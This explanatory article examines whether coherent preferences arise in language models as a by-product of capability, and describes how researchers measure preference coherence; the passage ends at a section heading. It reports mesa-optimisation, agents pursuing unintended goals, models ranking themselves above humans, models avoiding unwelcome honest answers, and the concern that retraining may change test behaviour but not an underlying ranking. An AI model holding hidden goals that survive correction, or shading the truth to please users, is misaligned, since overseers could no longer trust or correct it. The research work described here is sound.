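# Can coherent preferences arise in AI systems as a by-product of capability, without being trained?

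## What does it mean for coherent preferences to arise untrained?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. When researchers ask a model to choose between two outcomes, and repeat this with hundreds of other pairs, its choices may fit a single ranking from best to worst, or they may contradict one another. The model's preference coherence is the degree to which its choices fit such a ranking. Several research groups have measured it since early 2025, and some hold that it increases as models become more capable, although nobody trained the models to have it.

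*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) states the claim most explicitly: "Capability phase transitions can unlock preference coherence that was never directly trained." In this literature, a phase transition is a qualitative change that follows a fairly small increase in a model's size or training time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term without assuming that the change is abrupt or that a model's behaviour and internal workings change together.

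*Institutional AI* is a theoretical work about governing groups of AI agents, and it supports this sentence with two findings from other people's experiments. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that larger models' choices contradict one another less. Wei and colleagues (2022) documented more than 137 abilities that large models had and small ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. The sentence is an inference from these findings: coherence grows with scale, and some abilities appear unpredictably with scale, so coherence may appear unpredictably too.

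Untrained preferences also matter, according to Pierucci and colleagues, because preference structures "ride on general capabilities rather than on the explicit training target". If so, retraining a model to behave better might change its behavior in tests but not its underlying ranking. The model could then act differently in conditions the tests did not cover.

### Preferences, cycles and utility functions

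A preference is a stable disposition to choose one option over another, with or without feeling or consciousness. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *AI Revealed Preferences*, their study of which tasks 20 models choose to do, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

Suppose a researcher shows a model three outcomes, two at a time: global poverty falls by 10%, someone receives a kayak, and someone receives a pet parrot. The model must pick one from each pair, a format known as forced choice. It picks the fall in poverty over the kayak, the kayak over the parrot, and the fall in poverty over the parrot. These choices are coherent, which in decision theory means they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C,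 it also prefers A to C.

When both conditions hold for a finite list like this one, the choices can be represented by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Here the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 900, 2 and 1, because only their order matters.

If the model instead picked the parrot over the fall in poverty and kept its other two choices, its preferences would run in a circle, which is called a cycle. No utility function fits these preferences, because the number for the fall in poverty would have to be higher than the number for the kayak, which would have to be higher than the number for the parrot, which would have to be higher than the number for the fall in poverty.

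Three outcomes are too few to distinguish coherent preferences from random choice. They form three pairs, and choosing one outcome from each pair gives eight possible patterns. Six of these fit a ranking and two are cycles, so coin flips would produce a ranking three times in four. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and coin flips would produce a full ranking about once in ten million attempts. A low rate of cycles over a large set of outcomes therefore rules out chance.

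Coherence in this sense rules out preference cycles but little else. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option never produces a cycle, yet few people would say it has values. Philosophers often argue that utility representations are easy to construct, as Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar note in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They care more about whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases than whether some set of numbers fits the old ones.

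Coherent preferences are also not necessarily good. If every choice in the coherent version of the example were reversed, the model would rank the parrot above the kayak and both above a fall in poverty, and that ranking would be just as coherent. Ajayi and colleagues treat reasonable values and coherent values as separate requirements, and think an agent needs both before anyone can trust it. The distinction matters in practice because Mazeika and colleagues reported coherent rankings in which some models placed themselves above humans.

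### What the stages of training score

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model reads text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This produces a base model, which continues documents and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. No one rewards the model for making a choice during pretraining. Its score depends only on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

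Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert describes three methods, which developers use together. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, still token by token. In preference fine-tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate program called a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then shifts towards answers that score well. The best-known form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The newest method replaces the reward model with a check that a computer can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Given the same half-sentence about 2006, Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replied with two tidy sentences giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

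A training target is whatever a stage of training explicitly scores, such as the next token, a rater's approval or a correct result. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the usual targets. Fine-tuning on examples maximises the sum of log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the example answer y after the prompt x. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of Reward(x, y) over answers y that the model produces. Each term in either formula contains one prompt. A target for consistency would need at least two, and Pres and colleagues write it as φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), which is higher when the answers to two related prompts agree.

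In preference fine-tuning, raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The score doesn't depend on whether an answer is consistent with the model's answers to other users on related questions.

### Three readings of "never directly trained"

The phrase can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

1. Unscored: no training target measured consistency between answers.
2. Unintended: no one set out to give the model consistent preferences.
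3. Unfavoured: nothing in the training data or the rewards pushed towards consistency, even indirectly.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for helpful answers, and many users ask which of two ways to reach a city is cheaper. The coach costs 15 euros, the train 20 and the plane 60. One rater approves "coach" over the train, another approves "train" over the plane, and a third approves "coach" over the plane. Each rater sees only one question. The model's recommendations end up transitive because the approved answers follow the order of the prices. This consistency is unscored, since each reward depends on one answer alone, but it is still favoured, because rewarding correct answers also favours consistent ones.

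Pres and colleagues allow for this in general terms. Globally consistent predictions may emerge from targets that score one input at a time, they write, provided that the process behind the data is regular enough, the model is expressive enough and the data cover enough cases. (They doubt that more data will suffice in practice, which is why they want to train for consistency outright.)

The reward model is another plausible source of indirect pressure toward coherent preferences. Human judgments sometimes run in circles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. The standard reward model cannot represent these preferences. As Huang, Li and colleagues explain in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), it gives each answer a single number r and sets the probability that answer y beats answer y′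 to σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Numbers can always be ranked, so the reward contains no cycles even when the raters' judgments do. It is uncertain how far this effect extends. The ranking covers only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could still favor apples over bananas in one prompt, bananas over cherries in a second and cherries over apples in a third. The formula alone also cannot show that the pressure carries over to choices between outcomes.

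An effect can also be unintended and still come from the rewards. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. No developer asked for this, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from training on human feedback, which used to produce open flattery and now produces this quieter form. They use "emergent" both for preferences that training objectives do not explain and for preferences that nobody purposefully trained, and their argument sometimes supports only the second meaning. For example, they found that models avoid tedious tasks, which runs against the commercial interest of companies whose customers want tedious work done. That is a decent reason to think the aversion is unintended, but a weak reason to think that nothing in the data or rewards favoured it. It also concerns one particular preference rather than coherence,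 since a developer could deliberately train for consistency and still be surprised by what the consistent ranking contains.

Developers' intentions are at least partly documented. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude, and is used in training. A developer that publishes such a document plainly wants its model to have a stable set of values, whatever it intends about more specific preferences. Lambert sees such documents as one of the few tools for comparing what a model does with what its designers meant, and adds that outsiders do not know how hard each developer works to make the model comply.

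For newer models, even the assumption that coherence was "unscored" in training needs checking. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, observe that developers and researchers increasingly train models directly for coherence, for example by teaching a model to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines these methods as ones that push a model towards similar outputs across related inputs without needing labelled correct answers. Giving the same answer to reworded questions differs from having transitive preferences, but a model that ignores wording would probably have fewer cycles in its preferences. Such training doesn't make the preferences better, and Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which it amplified flattery.

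It is close to impossible to establish that training did not favour coherence, because someone would have to show that nothing in trillions of words of text or in any of the rewards favoured consistency. Under a weaker but workable definition, a preference structure is emergent if no training target scored its coherence and that coherence arose as a by-product of learning something else. The model in the travel example meets this definition.

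Pierucci and colleagues switch between the readings. They treat coherence as unscored when they contrast it with "the explicit training target", and as unintended when they say that models' regularities may not match what developers meant to instil. Their worry that retraining will leave the ranking in place depends on a stronger reading than either. If the raters in the travel example began to approve the fastest route instead of the cheapest, the model's ranking would very likely change with them, even though no target had ever scored it.

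### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence from *Institutional AI* is ambiguous about training. In context, it also makes four factual claims: that coherence rises with capability, that it rises suddenly, that the resulting preferences guide behaviour, and that training did not put them there. Any of these could be false while the others are true.

Researchers test whether coherence correlates with capability by ordering models on a capability index, a single score that summarises results on general benchmarks, and checking whether preference cycles become rarer as the score rises. Wang and colleagues found this trend in models' choices of which questions to answer. Ajayi and colleagues used a different test and found no such trend.

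A rise in coherence could be real but gradual. "Phase transition", in the sense of a sudden change, would then be the wrong description, and forecasting would be easier than Pierucci and colleagues fear, because measurements of today's models would provide some evidence about the next ones.

The claim about behaviour matters because most of the evidence consists of stated preferences, which are what a model says it would choose when its answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is what a model chooses when it must act on the choice, for example by doing the task it picked. Even revealed preferences only show what a model does when it is asked to choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly as an incentive for good work. They concluded that coherent choices in preference questionnaires are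 no evidence that the preferences affect what models do elsewhere.

A rise in coherence with capability does not show that coherence arises without training, though that is the conclusion people most often draw from it. If a developer trained each new model harder for consistency than the last, coherence would rise with capability because of the training. Something similar may affect existing comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that strong models' job preferences resemble those of other strong models more than those of weak ones, and they suggest different training as one possible explanation. They had no base models to compare, so they could not test which preferences come from pretraining and which from later training.

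## Why might greater capability make preferences more coherent?

If preferences become more coherent as capability rises, even though training doesn't directly reward coherence, there are at least five possible explanations. Incoherent agents may lose things they value, which gives them or their makers a reason to fix the incoherence. Training may favour a compact internal procedure that ranks options. A model that understands more may simply reproduce the rankings in human writing. Post-training may give the model one consistent persona. And a model that reasons before it answers can check the answer against its other commitments. Several of these explanations could be true together. The first has by far the largest literature, most of it older than the experiments on language models.

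### Avoiding loss

Suppose an agent owns a kayak and has 100 euros. It prefers a parrot to the kayak, a bicycle to the parrot and the kayak to the bicycle, and it will pay one euro to swap an item for one it prefers. A dealer can exploit these preferences with what philosophers call a money pump. He offers the agent the parrot for the kayak plus a euro, then the bicycle for the parrot plus a euro, then the kayak for the bicycle plus a euro. The agent now has its original kayak and 97 euros. After 33 rounds, it has the kayak and one euro.

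An agent follows a dominated strategy when it ends up worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The coherence argument generalises from cases like this. Its premises are that an agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function is open to dominated strategies, and that a sufficiently capable agent would avoid them. The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable agent will have preferences that fit a utility function. *Absolutist AI* (2023) traces the argument to Omohundro in 2008 and lists many later versions. In these, an advanced agent foresees that someone could lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and so has an incentive to change its preferences.

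The utility function in this argument has to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of utility 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with A as one prize to an otherwise identical lottery with B in its place. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

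The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that there are no coherence theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences fit a utility function, but their proof does not involve losses. The other theorems people cite either also leave out losses, concern beliefs rather than preferences, or assume completeness from the start. The link to losses comes from money pumps, which are arguments with disputable assumptions. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Gustafsson (2022) gave the most extensive set of these arguments. He offers a money pump for completeness, and his arguments for the other three conditions depend on completeness.

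Completeness can look trivial, because an agent that has to pick will pick something, and if it has no preference then surely it is indifferent. But it could also have a gap. Suppose an agent that hands out grants has no preference between giving a village clinic 10,000 euros and restoring a medieval fresco. Now add 100 euros to the clinic's grant. If the agent was indifferent, the extra money settles the matter. If it still has no preference, it wasn't indifferent; it just can't rank the two. (A single forced choice hides this, since the model must pick either way.)

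A dealer can try to exploit the gap. The agent holds the 10,000-euro clinic grant, and the dealer offers to swap it for the fresco. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. He then offers to swap the fresco for a 9,900-euro clinic grant. If the agent accepts again, it has lost 100 euros and gained nothing. But its preferences didn't require it to accept either offer, whereas the kayak agent acted on a strict preference at every step. *Absolutist AI* notes that the pump shows, at most, that agents with incomplete preferences *may* follow dominated strategies.

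Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never takes an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent gave up the 10,000-euro grant, so it refuses the 9,900-euro one and keeps the fresco. This violates none of its preferences, because it never preferred the smaller grant to the fresco. The rule requires an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead. Petersen (2023) developed a formal rule that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that a rational agent need not look like an expected utility maximiser.

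For explaining experiments on language models, the objection takes away less than it might seem to. An agent with a cycle of strict preferences is still open to the dealer with the kayak, whatever gaps it has elsewhere, and cycles are what many of the experiments look for. One can even prove a small theorem here: if an agent puts a price on every swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, then it has no cycles. (Giving the agent a price for every swap assumes completeness, so this doesn't rescue the original argument.)

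*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contains a more direct reply. John and David have to share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. They score three of the toppings like this:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they have incomplete preferences. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though making both moves would get them pepperoni, which they both prefer.

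John and David do better if they sign a contract before any offers arrive. Each gives up his veto with a probability chosen so that anchovy comes up as often as before. For example, John's concession might turn mushroom into anchovy in 10% of cases, and David's might turn anchovy into pepperoni in 20%. If a coin toss decides whether David's concession applies, then on average pepperoni replaces mushroom in 10% of cases, anchovy stays as common as it was, and each man's average score rises by 0.1. Whichever way the coin falls, the pair's new preferences fit a utility function (with anchovy and pepperoni tied if David keeps his veto). The essay's conclusion is that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because a system that has them gains by committing itself to more complete ones.

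Thornley answers that the loss comes not from the gaps in John and David's preferences but from the veto rule, which makes them judge each trade in isolation. The essay acknowledges a related oddity, that they ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign. It also assumes that they expect the same offers. Still, the oddity may matter less for AI than in the pizza example, since a designer or a training process could do the planning for an agent that never looks ahead. There is therefore still an incentive to complete one's preferences in some circumstances, though this is a much weaker result than a theorem.

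Bales (2023), cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argues that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and brings limited benefits. Company boards, for instance, decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclical preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent, yet companies do well enough. Exact maximisation is also computationally intractable. An agent short of computing power could satisfy the coherence conditions by switching to a simpler utility function, but it would then do worse according to its original one.

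### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

The kayak agent might not see a problem. By its own standards, losing three euros for nothing was bad, but each of the three swaps was an improvement. It's not clear why its judgment about the total loss should override its judgments about the swaps.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, leaves this question open but guesses that incoherent agents often do want to reform. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for an evenings-only membership. One could still call this rational by saying that the assistant just likes agreeing to things, since any behaviour fits some utility function invented afterwards. Grace replies that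 what matters is the assistant's actual internal preferences. If it cares about gym access and money but weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has some reason to make the weights consistent, however its purchases look from outside.

Pressure toward coherence can also come from outside the agent. Designers and training processes that select for success may remove incoherence that the agent itself doesn't mind, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace doesn't know how strong any of these pressures are, and observes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that advanced AI faces some pressure to become more coherent but won't necessarily do so.

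For language models, pressure from the training process looks like the most plausible of these. Pretraining involves no trades that could exploit incoherent preferences, and a model that answers one question at a time has no resources to lose through them. But reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as repairing a large program, would plausibly penalise a model that keeps undoing its own work. That would favour coherence about the things at stake in those tasks, which falls far short of a single ranking of poverty, kayaks and parrots. Developers can also reward a system for obeying certain rules regardless of the outcome, and *Absolutist AI* points out that coherence arguments wrongly assume developers never do this.

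If models become coherent by avoiding losses, base models should show little coherence, and coherence should be clearest in real actions where waste has consequences. Stated choices between outcomes that never came up in training should stay inconsistent, unless the model detects the inconsistency and is disposed to correct it.

### A learned procedure that ranks options

Pierucci and colleagues base much of their argument on another mechanism, mesa-optimisation, which they take from earlier theoretical work. Training uses an algorithm called gradient descent to search for a model that scores well, adjusting the numbers inside the model step by step. In mesa-optimisation, this search produces a model that contains its own search procedure, which considers options and selects the best by a criterion called the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective led to good scores during training, but it may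 differ from what training scored.

Training might produce such a procedure because it is compact. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs to compare. A model could store a separate answer for every pair, or it could store 500 scores and always pick the outcome with the higher one. If it computes the scores from a few features, such as how many people benefit and by how much, it needs to store even less. Like a reward model's scores, these scores cannot produce cycles, even though no one penalised cycles.

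Pierucci and colleagues list three conditions that favour the compact solution. Limited resources push training towards simple internal structures. Varied training tasks make storing answers impractical, because the number of situations grows much faster than the model. Tasks that need planning directly reward internal search. All three conditions apply more strongly as developers train models on more and harder material, so the mechanism would explain why coherence rises with capability.

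The weak step in this argument is inferring that a model ranks outcomes in the world because it contains a search. Training doesn't require a language model to compare 124,750 pairs of world events. A compact procedure for choosing chess moves would rank chess moves, and one for planning a proof would rank proof steps. A model could contain dozens of these procedures, with no common criterion, and still have inconsistent preferences about world events.

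The experiments that Pierucci and colleagues present as the most direct evidence of spontaneous goals don't close this gap. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents learned to open chests in a setting with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, they gathered every key, though they needed only half. In both games, the agents consistently followed something other than the intended goal. But an agent can learn to keep going right without any internal search, and these were small agents that learned by reward in a single game, not text predictors.

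If the mechanism operates in language models, it has the strongest implications of the five. The procedure would score any option the model can represent, including unfamiliar ones, and would guide the model's actions as well as its answers. It could arise in pretraining if the text were varied enough to favour it.

### Better comprehension

More capable models may simply be better at understanding the options they are asked to compare. People who write about poverty mostly treat a fall in it as good news, and as more important than someone getting a new parrot. A model that has learned to predict such writing has also learned this ordering, and will reproduce it to the extent that it understands the options.

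A little arithmetic shows how far this could go. Suppose human writing ranks three outcomes A, B and C in that order, and for each pair a model picks in line with the ranking with probability *p*, independently of the other pairs. It produces a cycle in two ways. Either it gets A against B and B against C right and A against C wrong, which has probability *p*²(1 − *p*), or it gets the first two wrong and the third right, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². These add up to *p*(1 − *p*). A model that guesses (*p* = 0.5) produces cycles 25% of the time, one that is right 80% of the time produces them 16% of the time, and at 99% the rate falls to about 1%. The ranking is the same throughout, and only the error rate has changed. (Real errors would cluster on close calls, so the figures are only illustrative.)

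Models seem to share some broad human rankings. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Takemoto (2023), who gave language models the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Like people, the models favored humans over pets and more lives over fewer. But they were more uncompromising than people, and PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in particular departed from human judgments, so copying people can't fully explain the models' rankings.

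Better comprehension of human writing also has trouble explaining some of the unusual preferences models express. Some of the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested ranked themselves above humans, which is not the consensus in human writing. On most comparisons, there is no consensus to learn. Writers generally agree that less poverty is better, but not on whether a kayak is preferable to a parrot, so even a model that understood everything it read would have to get that preference from somewhere else.

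If this account is right, base models should be nearly as coherent as assistants, provided researchers can get them to answer the question. Coherence should drop for invented or obscure outcomes that no one has written about. A model can know how people rank two outcomes without being disposed to bring either about, so the account implies nothing about action. The arithmetic alone can't confirm the account, because anything that makes errors rarer would produce the same fall in cycles.

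### One steady speaker

Pretraining text comes from millions of writers who disagree, and a base model has to guess which sort of writer it is continuing. Three perfectly consistent writers are enough to cause trouble:

- The first ranks the parrot over the kayak over the bicycle.
- The second ranks the kayak over the bicycle over the parrot.
- The third ranks the bicycle over the parrot over the kayak.

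If the model imitates each of the three writers a third of the time, it picks the parrot over the kayak, the kayak over the bicycle, and the bicycle over the parrot, each two times in three. Better comprehension won't remove this cycle, because the model has understood all three writers correctly.

Post-training could make a model's preferences more coherent by having it speak as one character, the assistant, in every conversation. If that character ranks options consistently, the model's answers will reflect that ranking. Capability would matter because a stronger model can stay in character across more varied prompts and work out what the character would say about subjects missing from its training examples.

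Some findings fit this explanation better than they fit comprehension. Sachdeva (2025), as summarised by Pierucci and colleagues, gave models everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Each model's answers were fairly consistent, but the models agreed little with one another. If they had all learned the same ranking from roughly the same internet text, they should have agreed more. A comparison of 51 models on the Moral Machine dilemmas likewise found that proprietary models leaned towards utilitarian answers and open-source models towards rule-based ones, which looks more like a result of how developers train them than of comprehension. However, shared comprehension would easily explain why Wang and colleagues found similar job preferences among strong models, though developers training similar assistants would explain it too.

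It's also unclear how much of the preference ranking the character determines. A polite, honest, helpful assistant need not have any view about kayaks, and any view the model makes up might change with the wording of the question. This account also implies that if a user asks the model to play a pirate, the ranking should change to the pirate's. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it would test the account directly.

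This mechanism is also the hardest to call "untrained". Training may not score the coherence of preferences, but developers deliberately try to make the assistant consistent from one conversation to the next, so coherent preferences would be a by-product of work towards a very similar goal.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before answering, which can expose conflicts between their preferences. A model that would otherwise pick the parrot over the fall in poverty might first write that helping many people matters more than one person's pet, and then pick the fall in poverty.

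Pierucci and colleagues come close to this idea when they claim that new reasoning routines at larger scales allow "self-consistent choice without being separately specified". They don't describe how, but they cite Ganguli's finding that moral self-correction appears at about 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and improves as models grow. So some ability to revise an answer on reflection seems to come with size, though revising a morally bad answer is not the same as removing a cycle in preferences.

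Researchers usually ask about each pair of options in a fresh conversation, so a model can't keep its answers consistent by looking up what it said about other pairs. It has to work out general principles again each time, and it may not arrive at the same ones. If it always chooses by estimating how many people each option benefits, its choices will be transitive, because it is comparing numbers. But reasoning can also lead it to a different principle for each pair. A model might pick the parrot over the kayak because a parrot is company, the kayak over the bicycle because the user lives by a lake, and the bicycle over the parrot because it is useful every day. These choices form a cycle, even though there is a sensible reason for each.

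If reasoning makes preferences more coherent, turning it off should make the same model's preferences less coherent. Base models should show little coherence, since they don't normally reason before giving a short answer. Unfamiliar outcomes should reduce coherence less than they would in a model that relies on familiar rankings, because a principle about how many people benefit applies to invented disasters as well as real ones. A model's actions should follow its ranking only when it reasons about them first and that written reasoning determines what it does.

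### What each explanation predicts

Some of these mechanisms support Pierucci and colleagues' worry about retraining more than others. A learned ranking procedure might well survive retraining. If the ranking belongs to the assistant character, developers can presumably change it by changing the character. If the model's answers only reflect how people rank things, the model may have no ranking of its own.

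The predictions below follow from the mechanisms, and each row assumes that one mechanism works alone.

| Explanation | Base models | Unfamiliar outcomes | Real actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding loss | Little coherence | Little, unless the model revises its own preferences | Coherent where waste has a cost |
| Learned ranking procedure | Coherent, if pretraining is varied enough | Coherent | Coherent, with the same ranking as in stated choices |
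| Better comprehension | Nearly as coherent as assistants | Less coherent | No prediction |
| One steady speaker | Less coherent, unless the prompt fixes a speaker | Coherent as far as the character's views extend | Coherent while the model stays in character |
| Reasoning before answering | Little coherence | Fairly coherent, if the model applies the same principles | Coherent when reasoning comes first and determines the action |

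## How is preference coherence measured in a language model?

Most researchers measure preference coherence with a procedure that Mazeika and colleagues set out in 2025. They write a list of outcomes, ask the model many times to choose between pairs of them, and convert the answers into probabilities. They then fit a utility function to those probabilities and check how well it predicts choices left out of the fit. Decisions at each step can raise or lower the coherence a study reports.

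### From answers to probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, each described in about a sentence. They include a kayak, a fall in poverty, an asteroid impact that devastates Earth, and a job as a fry cook at McDonald's. In each prompt, the researchers labeled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter.

A single answer reveals little, because language models choose their words partly at random. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how closely its choice follows the scores. At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score, and at higher temperatures lower-scoring tokens become more likely. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used temperature 1 and asked each prompt ten times with the outcomes in each order. If a model picks the kayak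 seven times out of ten when it is option A and five times out of ten when it is option B, its estimated probability of picking the kayak is 12 in 20, or 60%.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can skip the repetition and read the scores directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for choices between financial assets. If u is the score of each letter and τ is the temperature, and the model considers only the two letters, then

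P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

A gap of 1 between the scores gives option A a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. The model looks more decisive at the lower temperature even though its scores are the same, so studies that use different temperatures aren't directly comparable. Ajayi and colleagues, for instance, used temperature 0.

Asking about every pair soon takes too many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, for a total of 102,960 queries. With 500 outcomes and 20 answers per pair, the total would be about 2.5 million. Mazeika and colleagues instead start with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. They fit a utility function, query new pairs of outcomes that have close utilities and few comparisons so far, and fit again. *Pre-training interventions,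 ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar method to rank 500 concepts from 12,500 comparisons, a tenth of the possible pairs.

Researchers can reduce the number of queries they need by asking mostly about pairs of outcomes that the model seems to value about equally, with fewer easy comparisons. But models are least consistent on close calls, so a model will look less coherent if researchers test the fit on these pairs than if they test it on randomly chosen ones.

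### Fitting a utility function

An ordinary utility function can't represent a model that picks the kayak 60% of the time. Researchers therefore assume that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next. In the Thurstonian model, named after L. L. Thurstone, who published on comparative judgment in 1927, the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx². Each time the question comes up, both outcomes get a fresh draw, and the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, then

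P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) falls below z.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, the parrot has a mean of 0.2, and both variances are 0.25. The difference in means is 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is about 0.71. Dividing gives 1.13, and Φ(1.13) is about 0.87, so the model should pick the kayak 87% of the time. If both variances were 1, that figure would fall to 71%. *Pre-training interventions* fixes every variance at 1, so only the means can account for differences in how firmly the model chooses. It then scores decisiveness from 0, for a model that is ambivalent about everything, to 1, for a model that always picks the higher-ranked item.

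A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. This procedure produces means and variances for any data, even coin flips, so they aren't evidence of coherence by themselves. Researchers therefore set some pairs aside before fitting and test the predictions on them. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the language model more often picked the outcome with the higher predicted probability. Guessing would score 50%. Zhou and Ackerman used a ranking in further experiments only if its held-out accuracy was above 85%.

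Cycles lower this accuracy. If a model picks the parrot over the kayak, the kayak over the bicycle and the bicycle over the parrot, no ranking can match more than two of the three choices. Close calls lower it too, even in a model that behaves exactly as the formula predicts. With 20 answers per pair, an outcome that the model has a 55% chance of picking each time will be picked in fewer than half the answers about a quarter of the time.

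Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the ranking stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions inside long logs of software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across all these changes. This stability is separate from transitivity, since a model's rankings could be transitive in both English and Korean but differ between the two languages.

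The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single score β. Wang and colleagues add a term α for position bias, the tendency to pick whichever option is in a certain place:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_first − β_second + α)))

Scores are on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. Some position biases were far larger than 200 points. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between work tasks, its position bias (α) was 964 points, which multiplies the odds of choosing the first option by 257.

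Averaging over both orders and fitting α can give different results. Suppose a model prefers one task to another by 100 points and has a bias of 200 points towards whichever comes first. It picks the preferred task 85% of the time when that task comes first and 36% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives 64% after removing the bias. As the bias grows, the average approaches 50%, while the fitted preference stays the same as long as there are enough answers to estimate it.

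### What the cycle rate measures

Researchers can also count cycles, which doesn't require fitting anything. They draw three options at random, have the model choose between each pair, and record how often the choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, which is close to the highest possible rate when there are hundreds of options.

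A model that follows a fixed ranking with probability *p* produces cycles at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 9% at *p* = 0.9 and about 1% at *p* = 0.99. So a larger model that produces fewer cycles than a smaller one may have a more coherent ranking, or it may be more decisive about the same ranking.

Decisiveness alone doesn't show that a model's preferences are coherent. If a model had a firm favourite in every pair, but the favourites matched the results of coin flips, it would give the same answers every time and about a quarter of its triples would still be cycles. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and acknowledge that by itself it could reflect a random arrangement of preferences. A very low cycle rate does show that there is a ranking, but a fall in the rate from one model to the next is hard to interpret.

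Repeating the questions helps to separate the two kinds of incoherence. If a model follows its ranking 80% of the time, its single answers form cycles in 16% of triples. If researchers ask each question 11 times and take the majority answer, that answer follows the ranking almost 99% of the time, and the cycle rate drops to about 1%. The cycle rate of the model with arbitrary favourites stays at 25% however often they ask. To interpret a cycle rate, readers therefore need to know how many answers were used to determine each choice.

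### When the model always answers "A"

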